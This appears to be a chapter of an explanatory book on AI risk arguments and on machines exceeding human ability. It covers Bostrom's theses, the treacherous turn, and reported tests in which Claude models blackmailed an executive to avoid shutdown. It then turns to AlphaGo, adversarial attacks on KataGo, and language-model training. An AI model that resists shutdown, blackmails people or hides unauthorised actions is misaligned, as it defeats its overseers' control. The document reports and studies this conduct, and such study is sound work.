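### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky later changed his mind completely. The AI developer Ben Goertzel, who knew him in those years, describes the change in *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky at first seemed more excited than frightened. In Goertzel's view, Yudkowsky gradually came to see how hard it is to define "friendly to humans", and how hard it would be to keep a machine friendly while it redesigned itself. He also came to distrust people's ability to reason about such things without fooling themselves.

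In autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky described his early position as a bet he thought he could not lose. He reasoned that a superintelligence would discover life's objective purpose if there was one, and that if there was none, nothing of value would be lost when it destroyed everyone. The second claim failed first, because people care about their lives and their children whether or not life has an objective purpose. He had partly seen this in 1998, when he wrote that his plan might be suicidal if morality depends on the observer. Some years later he came to think of an AI as a powerful process that steers the world towards a target, with nothing inside it that would recognise a bad target as bad.

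But Yudkowsky kept his 1998 argument that a short list of built-in rules would go wrong. He had first concluded from it that people should leave the rules out and trust the machine to find the truth. Once he stopped believing that the truth would motivate the machine, the same argument implied that people had to specify its values extremely well, and that nobody knew how. He ended up more pessimistic than Bostrom had been in their exchange.

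### Bostrom's two theses

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people raise ethical problems quite different from those of ordinary automation. The paper used the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which became the standard example. He stated the general argument as two theses in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*. Both theses rely on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve ends. This definition doesn't include moral wisdom, so a brilliant poisoner counts as intelligent.

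The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the length and height of a room.

In the basic argument, a planner has to predict the results of its possible actions and rank those results from better to worse. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search for good plans, but it does not by itself change the ranking. If a programmer reverses the scores in a chess program so that it rates lost positions highest, the program will search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it used to search for ways to win.

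The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being must act morally. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. His reply depends on the narrow definition of intelligence, but the thesis is still not trivial, because skill at planning is enough to make a machine dangerous.

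In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue them. One such agent could be a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of park benches.

1. It has a reason to stay in operation, because it expects fewer benches if someone switches it off.
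2. It has a reason to protect its goal. If people reprogram it to build bridges, there will be fewer benches, and it judges the change by the goal it has now.
3. It has a reason to become more intelligent, since better plans yield more benches.
4. It has a reason to improve its technology, since better factories do too.
5. It has a reason to acquire materials and energy, because benches require both.

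Nothing in this list involves fear of death or love of power. People want to survive partly because evolution gave them that desire, whereas the machine works out that survival is useful for making benches. It would stop trying to survive if it became certain that somebody else would make more benches without it. An observer who sees it resist shutdown might think it has a human motive, and would then badly misjudge what else it cares about.

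### Why ability changes the danger

Neither thesis implies that a machine will attack anybody. Whether it does also depends on what it could gain. Suppose a machine can get 40 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people. If it resists them, it gets everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. Resistance is then the better choice only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent.

A machine of about human ability would face police forces, armies and several billion people, so its chance of winning might be one in a thousand. Cooperation is then worth 400 times as much to it as resistance. For a machine that can outplan everyone together, the chance might be 90 per cent, so it will resist even though its goal is the same. Bostrom calls such a change a treacherous turn, in which the machine behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. People can learn little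 from its earlier good behaviour, since a friendly machine and a patient hostile one would both have behaved that way.

The argument depends heavily on the figure of 40 per cent. A machine that can get 99 per cent of what it wants by cooperating has little reason to fight, and one that cares about people for their own sake has even less. The danger is greatest when a machine's goals have no natural limit and leave people out.

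A machine with human motives would rarely have such a goal. Most people stop wanting more of most things at some point, and they care about at least a few other people. Even a ruthless dictator needs farmers and soldiers, and so has to keep most of the population alive. A superhuman machine with robots could eventually do without farmers and soldiers. A human-like one might still become a tyrant, but it would probably want subjects, and people would have some idea how to bargain with it. The machine that wants benches could use the atoms in people's bodies and would have no reason to keep people alive.

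Human-likeness also protects people when they give careless instructions. A human assistant told to make everyone smile knows what the speaker means and cares about it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine carries out the same instruction by paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles. A superintelligence would understand that nobody wanted this, but if its goal is smiles and not whatever the speaker meant, that understanding gives it no reason to correct the mistake. An ordinary program that misreads an instruction can also do a lot of damage, but people usually notice and stop it.

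### Reasons to expect something better

Some moral realists, philosophers who believe in objective moral truths, would still defend the young Yudkowsky's expectation. Chalmers associates the idea that greater rationality brings better values with Kant, and the opposing view with Hume. For the expectation to hold, a superintelligence must discover the moral truths, and discovering them must be enough to motivate it. Bostrom's clever villains count against the second condition. A realist can reply that the villains never fully understood what they did, but this is hard to test if good behaviour is the only accepted sign of full understanding.

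Even if the realists are right, the machine might not want what people want. It would do what is good, and people might not like that. Yudkowsky accepted this in 1998, when he wrote that he would side with the minds beyond the Singularity if it came to a choice between them and humanity.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, starts from a premise close to Bostrom's but reaches a reassuring conclusion. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People have such drives because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival, and a machine will lack them unless somebody builds them in. This is a good answer to films in which robots rebel out of resentment, but it is weaker against instrumental convergence, which needs no built-in drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun using the example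 of a robot sent for coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then deliver the coffee. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. They therefore disagree mainly about engineering, particularly whether people will get the safeguards right before the machine is powerful enough to make mistakes irreversible.

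In the 1998 discussion of Vinge, Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligent machine would want to dominate the things people care about. He observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth. In his "Limited AI" scenario, machines occupy some niche that people do not seriously use, and human life goes on much as before. People might even benefit from the machines, as they do from the fungus that makes penicillin.

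The Feynman example relies on human psychology, since Feynman had other interests and a limited appetite for power. The comparison with bacteria is better because it involves no shared motives, but people kill bacteria wherever they get in the way, and bacteria survive partly because people can't get rid of them. An AI with a modest goal, such as proving one theorem and then stopping, seems quite possible. But if people build many superhuman machines, nearly all of them would have to have modest goals, or the modest ones would have to restrain the others.

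Goertzel attacks the theses themselves. He grants that orthogonality may be true in principle, but so, he points out, may a person's head reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken without violating physics. He cares about which goals will actually accompany great intelligence. He also objects that the "wide range" of goals in the instrumental convergence thesis could mean 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and that nobody knows enough to say which. He suspects that self-preservation is on the list of instrumental goals because the people who wrote it are animals, as if a dog had predicted that all future superdogs would want meat and a run in the fields.

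Goertzel adds that engineers will build and teach particular machines, which will develop among people, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky's colleagues liked to argue that a random mind would almost certainly not care about humanity. Goertzel replies that we can infer little from this about a mind that people have educated.

These objections are strong against anyone who treats the theses as proof that disaster is likely. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a very intelligent machine will not necessarily be good. Estimating the probability of disaster requires evidence about how people actually build machines. Goertzel's argument about competition is less comforting. He expects machines that are free to create successors quite unlike themselves to outcompete machines that preserve their goals. That may be so, but a line of machines selected only for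 power would still use up resources, and its eventual goals would owe little to its human teachers.

Goertzel also suggests running experiments to find out when machines below human level turn on their creators. Researchers have since begun to do something like this.

### Characters learned from human writing

Bostrom allowed that a machine might inherit human motives if its makers copied them from a person, for example by simulating a brain. The inheritance is less direct in large language models, which learn to continue text that people wrote, full of human motives and reasons. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, argues that developers should at least teach models to be good in the way people teach one another. She thinks of Claude as neither quite someone nor something, and compares how training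 shaped its habits to how childhood shapes a person's.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well this kind of teaching works. They used tests in which a model believes it is working alone as an agent and finds that it can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests, and it reads in company emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The other tests offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials (Claude Opus 4).

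One model that chose blackmail reasoned that a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to prevent the shutdown. That reasoning could have come from Bostrom's list. Kutasov and colleagues favour a different explanation. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as machines do in science fiction. As evidence, they found that a model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both explanations can be true, because writers who invent scheming machines give them sensible reasons to scheme. If the second is right, models learn people's fears about machines from human writing, as well as people's decency.

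The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
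| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect until they included good reasons. In the last row's examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This training looks quite unlike the tests, but it worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases that resembled them. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for bad behaviour. The crucial step in making the advice examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

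In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. About 12,000 of the stories showed a character with good mental health, who sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The researchers were deliberately using human psychology as a model for a machine's character. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning.

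A trained model is not a random mind, which supports Goertzel's view. But models do not seem to adopt their trained character completely. After training on documents, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI tried a similar method, with less encouraging results, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Its researchers trained versions of a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, and found no substantial difference between them in realistic chats and agent tasks. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The results suggest that success depends on details nobody yet understands well. They do not refute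 Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI calls them early and its models and documents differed from Anthropic's.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks, gives a broader assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing in December 2026, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His assessment fits one finding from Kutasov and colleagues' May study, that training on dilemmas close to the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Some training does carry over to new situations, but developers often learn only afterwards whether it has.

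### From today's models to superhuman ones

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) writes that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. Choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what an average person would want would be a close call for him, but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because several things that make the present evidence encouraging would change once models exceed the human level.

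Safety tests cover only a limited range of situations. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. If a perfect score means no blackmail in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and even that limit holds only for situations like those in the test. A superhuman machine would often face options that no tester had thought of.

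More capable models also get better at noticing that a situation is artificial, as OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment*. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. That is good news about those models, but it also shows that test results can understate how well a model behaves as well as overstate it.

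No model in these experiments could have overpowered the people who ran them. In the calculation about resistance, a weak machine cooperates whatever its goal is, so its cooperation is poor evidence about its goal. The blackmail tests avoid part of this problem by giving the model an option that seems likely to work, but they cannot give it a believable chance of taking control of a country. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on larger models, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. *Returning to ARC* observes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and safer training usually expect these methods to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and several methods could fail at about the same time.

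A machine may also have less to learn from human writing as its abilities move further from ours. That writing contains countless examples of how decent people treat their equals, and many of how they treat children and animals, but no first-hand account of being far more capable than all of humanity. On that subject, a model can learn only from what people have imagined.

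## AlphaGo to AlphaZero: game programs that stopped learning from people

A model cannot get examples of superhuman ability from human writing, but a program that plays board games can generate them by playing against itself. The rules determine which moves are legal and who won, so nobody needs to know the best move in advance. Between 2015 and 2018, Google DeepMind gradually stopped training its programs on people's games, and the programs became stronger.

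Earlier chess programs took their skill from people more directly. IBM's Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, but judged them by rules that human experts had helped to write. This approach worked badly for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from examples.

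### AlphaGo's human teachers

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training AlphaGo in stages. The first was imitation learning, in which a neural network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. At this stage, small gains in accuracy at predicting human moves made AlphaGo a much stronger player.

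They then copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games. It also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

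AlphaGo also needed a second kind of network to estimate who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. Positions within a game are so similar that a collection of human games contains far fewer independent examples than positions. They solved the problem by having AlphaGo's networks play 30 million games and taking one position from each.

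AlphaGo still benefited from human examples when it searched through possible continuations to choose a move. The imitation network guided this search better than the stronger self-play network did. The researchers presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In the second game, its 37th move went against centuries of conventional wisdom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can find such moves because it rewards whatever works, even if no person has done it before.

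### AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero (2017), a version of AlphaGo trained without any human games. It began with random settings, so at first it played at random. Its single network gives each legal move a probability and predicts who will win. Training repeated four steps.

1. In each position, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and gives a bonus to moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
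2. The program chooses among the moves the search tried most, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. A training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its predictions come closer to the actual results.
4. The updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over and plays the next games.

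The third step reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of z, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of the search that went to that move. The last term discourages large values of θ, the network's settings.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the search tries them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Their shares of the 1,600 simulations are 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so training raises the second move's probability. The next search starts from a better first guess and can spend more of its simulations on good moves.

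The search can teach the network because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The results of games also correct its misjudgements, but only those that a player exploits.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, although DeepMind had trained that version for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat the same version 100–0, using four specialised chips against 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues compared it with its predecessors:

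| Program | Human games in training | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes, to begin with | beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | none | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating people. It still became far stronger than human players, so starting with human examples does not limit a program to human ability if it can then learn from results. AlphaGo Zero beat Master, but the match does not show whether learning from human games held Master back, because Master also used features of the board that engineers had chosen by hand.

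Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of knowledge about how to play well, but people still supplied the rules, the scoring and the learning method, and designed the network to suit a square grid.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. It later found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations new to them. But it was slow to learn ladders, zigzag chases across the board that human beginners learn early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another self-taught program, often misplayed ladders too.

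### One method for three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The researchers trained a separate copy of the new program, AlphaZero, for each game, with almost identical settings. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. But 5,000 chips were generating games at the same time, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as they did in those four hours.

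*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the final matches. Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew 839. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. It won much more clearly in shogi, taking 91.2 per cent of games. In Go, it won 61 per cent of games against AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. It often gave up pieces early for an advantage that came much later. It played more like a person than Stockfish did, although Stockfish had learned far more from people. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

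### Predicting people and playing well

To find out what self-play had added, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but on human games. They then tested the networks on games between professionals. The last column shows error, so lower is better, and always predicting an even game would give an error of 0.25.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
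|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, was beating it within 24 hours. In 2016, better prediction had made AlphaGo stronger because the network was still learning things that good human players knew. Past that level, playing better can require moves that a person would not make.

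The self-play networks were better than the network trained on human games at predicting which professional would win, though one sentence in the manuscript states the reverse. A network has to model a player's habits and mistakes to predict a move, but it mainly has to judge the position to predict the winner. The comparison is not entirely fair to the network trained on human games, because its training gave very little weight to predicting winners, to stop it memorising results.

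The gap of about five percentage points in predicting moves is consistent with a large difference in playing strength. Many moves in a game are obvious to any good player, so two players of very different strength can agree on most of them, but one serious mistake can lose the game.

Chess researchers have built programs that aim to match human moves instead of winning. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tried weakening Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search, but this did not make its play more human. The strongest version was usually the best predictor of even relatively weak players' moves, although it plays far better than they do. A weakened engine can lose as often as a person without making the mistakes a person makes.

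They then took the design of AlphaZero's network, trained it on human games and removed the search. The result was Maia, a set of nine models for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Each model was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine with a single model that takes the ratings of both players as an input. They compared it with older programs, including Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero:

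| Program | Moves predicted, players rated up to 1600 | Moves predicted, strongest group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 36.9% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| Maia for players rated 1100 | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| Maia for players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 53.9% |

Leela, which learned from self-play, predicted people's moves better than Stockfish did, consistent with Sadler's impression of AlphaZero. It even predicted the strongest group's moves better than the Maia model trained on players rated 1100. A program that has never seen a human game can therefore play more like a strong player than a program trained to imitate weaker players does, because strong players and strong programs both tend to find good moves.

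Newer models separate the two goals further. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies how Maia-2 can choose a different move when only the rating setting changes. *Otter* (2026) adds the history of the game and information about time, and predicts 55.2 per cent of human moves, compared with 47.6 per cent for a version that uses only the position. A person's choice often depends on how the players reached the position or how much time they have left, but the best move hardly does.

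*Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *Matilda* also reports that KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a separate network for imitating people, which can copy players of a chosen strength and period. Programs that imitate people and programs built to play as well as possible are both useful, because players sometimes want a sparring partner and sometimes want the best move.

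### How long programs stayed at human level

Chess and Go programs took decades to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of a champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time for chess at about 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time for Go at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, chess programs for personal computers start at a rating of 1631 in 1984 and surpass the best human players by 2005, gaining nearly 60 points a year.

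AlphaGo Zero took a day and a half to go from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The decades in the first set of figures are mostly the time people needed to find good methods and build fast enough computers. Once both existed, a program could learn quickly. People can therefore have a long warning that machines are approaching human level and still have little time once they get close. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, and by January 2017 AlphaGo Master had beaten the world's best players 60–0.

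Programs in both games kept improving after they passed the human level. In chess, AI Impacts counts 11 years of improvement between superhuman play and the highest level reached by 2020. The best human players improved too, and AI Impacts thinks the highest human rating on record, 2882, is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

People also kept a useful role for a while after machines overtook them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Such teams seem to have lost their advantage by about the mid-2010s, though no single match marks its end. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, a web survey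 of human–machine teams, cites the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that groups of programs now choose between conflicting recommendations better than a person does.

As a program improves, a person who corrects its moves can stop being useful without playing any worse. Suppose the person corrects 60 per cent of the program's mistakes but replaces 5 per cent of its good moves with worse ones. If the program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 moves, the person corrects 60 and spoils 45 good moves, so the team plays better than the program alone. If an improved program makes only ten mistakes, the person corrects six and spoils about 50 good moves, so the team plays worse.

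### How a bad player beat KataGo

KataGo learned from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

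The opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to play well above the best people. Searching further helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. A human player can easily see the threat. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

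KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This almost completely stopped the original attack, but the attacker began winning again after more training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

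| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all used variations on the ring. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. The defences made attacks harder, but the researchers always found an attack that worked. They also found a different trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

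Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the same trick works against several self-taught programs and two types of network. This fits how self-play works, because if neither copy of a program can attack a ring, neither will lose a game by misjudging one, and the results will never correct the mistake. People meet opponents with different styles and can explain a trick to one another after seeing it once. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents but did not test this.

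KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who do not know the trick, and nobody seems to have used the trick in the three years before the researchers found it. KataGo's results against ordinary players did not reveal the weakness. By Elo ratings, a player who loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against a program that beats champions, but this opponent won nearly every game. Superhuman results against the usual opponents are therefore poor evidence that a program will avoid mistakes obvious to people, especially when someone is looking for them.

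### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program can also contain knowledge about a game that people lack, and people may be able to learn some of it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts beyond what people already know. A concept here is a pattern in the network's internal activity that is associated with a way of playing. They kept patterns that they could teach to another network using example positions and that seemed to be missing from human games.

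The researchers then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at solving such positions. They learned from well-chosen examples, as AlphaGo had once learned from human games, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

The study tested only four players, and solving selected positions is easier than using an idea in a real game, where nobody tells the player that there is something to find. It is also hard to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts they could not teach to another network. The players were grandmasters, and someone who knew less about chess might have seen the same positions and AlphaZero's moves without understanding why the moves were good.

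## Language models: trained on human text, tested on problems no person had solved

AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules of chess and Go decide who has won. Most of what people write about has no such rules, and language models begin by learning from human writing. The assumption that a machine's ability comes from people therefore looks much more plausible for language models than for game programs. If it holds, a system that learns from human writers should become about as good as they are, but no better.

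### The argument for a ceiling

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. It does best when its predictions match what people wrote. That text includes people's usual mistakes and no work beyond human ability. If most writers get a question wrong, the wrong answer is the most likely continuation, and training pushes the model towards it.

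In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a historical version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to test their ideas against the world to get from the first explanation to the second. The same year, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained that models resembled excellent students, who answer the questions they are given and rarely doubt what they have read.

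The argument's first step is weak. Yudkowsky observed in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist only has to report how an experiment came out, but a model that predicts the results section of the paper has to work out the result from the description of the method. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that no human writer has. Those abilities might never show, however, because a model asked about an unsolved problem would probably predict what a person would write, which is that nobody knows. That answer would conceal the model's ability, much as the dropped carry did for Turing's machine.

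### Pooling many people

If nine independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. A model that learns from many people and gives their most common answer can therefore be right more often than any of them.

Pooling judgments removes the errors that people make individually but strengthens the ones they share, so it works only if the judges tend to be right and make their mistakes independently. If nine independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time.

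Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to continue the written moves of games between weak players. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on those by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a rating of about 1500.

The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest choice. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, at a temperature of 1 it plays them in those proportions, even if some are blunders. At 0.1 it plays the first more than 99 per cent of the time. The chess models outperformed the players they learned from only at temperatures near zero, where they nearly always played the move those players most often chose. A third model, which learned from players rated up to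 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers attributed this to less variety in those players' games, which left fewer separate mistakes to cancel out.

A rating of 1500 is ordinary for a casual online player, so these models played better than the people they learned from but far worse than the best human players. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two more ways to exceed the sources. A model can draw on different people's expertise for different questions, and it can combine facts that no single person has put together. Combining facts matters most for research, because a field's best mathematician may never have read the paper from another field that contains the missing step.

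### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Pooling still draws on what people wrote, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers can train a model without anyone's solution to copy. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer can be checked, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and the model makes several attempts. A checker marks each attempt, and training then favours the successful ones, as it favoured the winner's moves in AlphaGo.

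One common version compares each attempt with the average of its group. If four of 16 attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so training strengthens each success more than it weakens each failure. If all 16 attempts fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had first learned to predict text and was then trained on problems with checkable answers, without any worked solutions from people. This training raised the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. When the model answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent, so pooling helped here too, this time across the model's own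 attempts rather than across judges.

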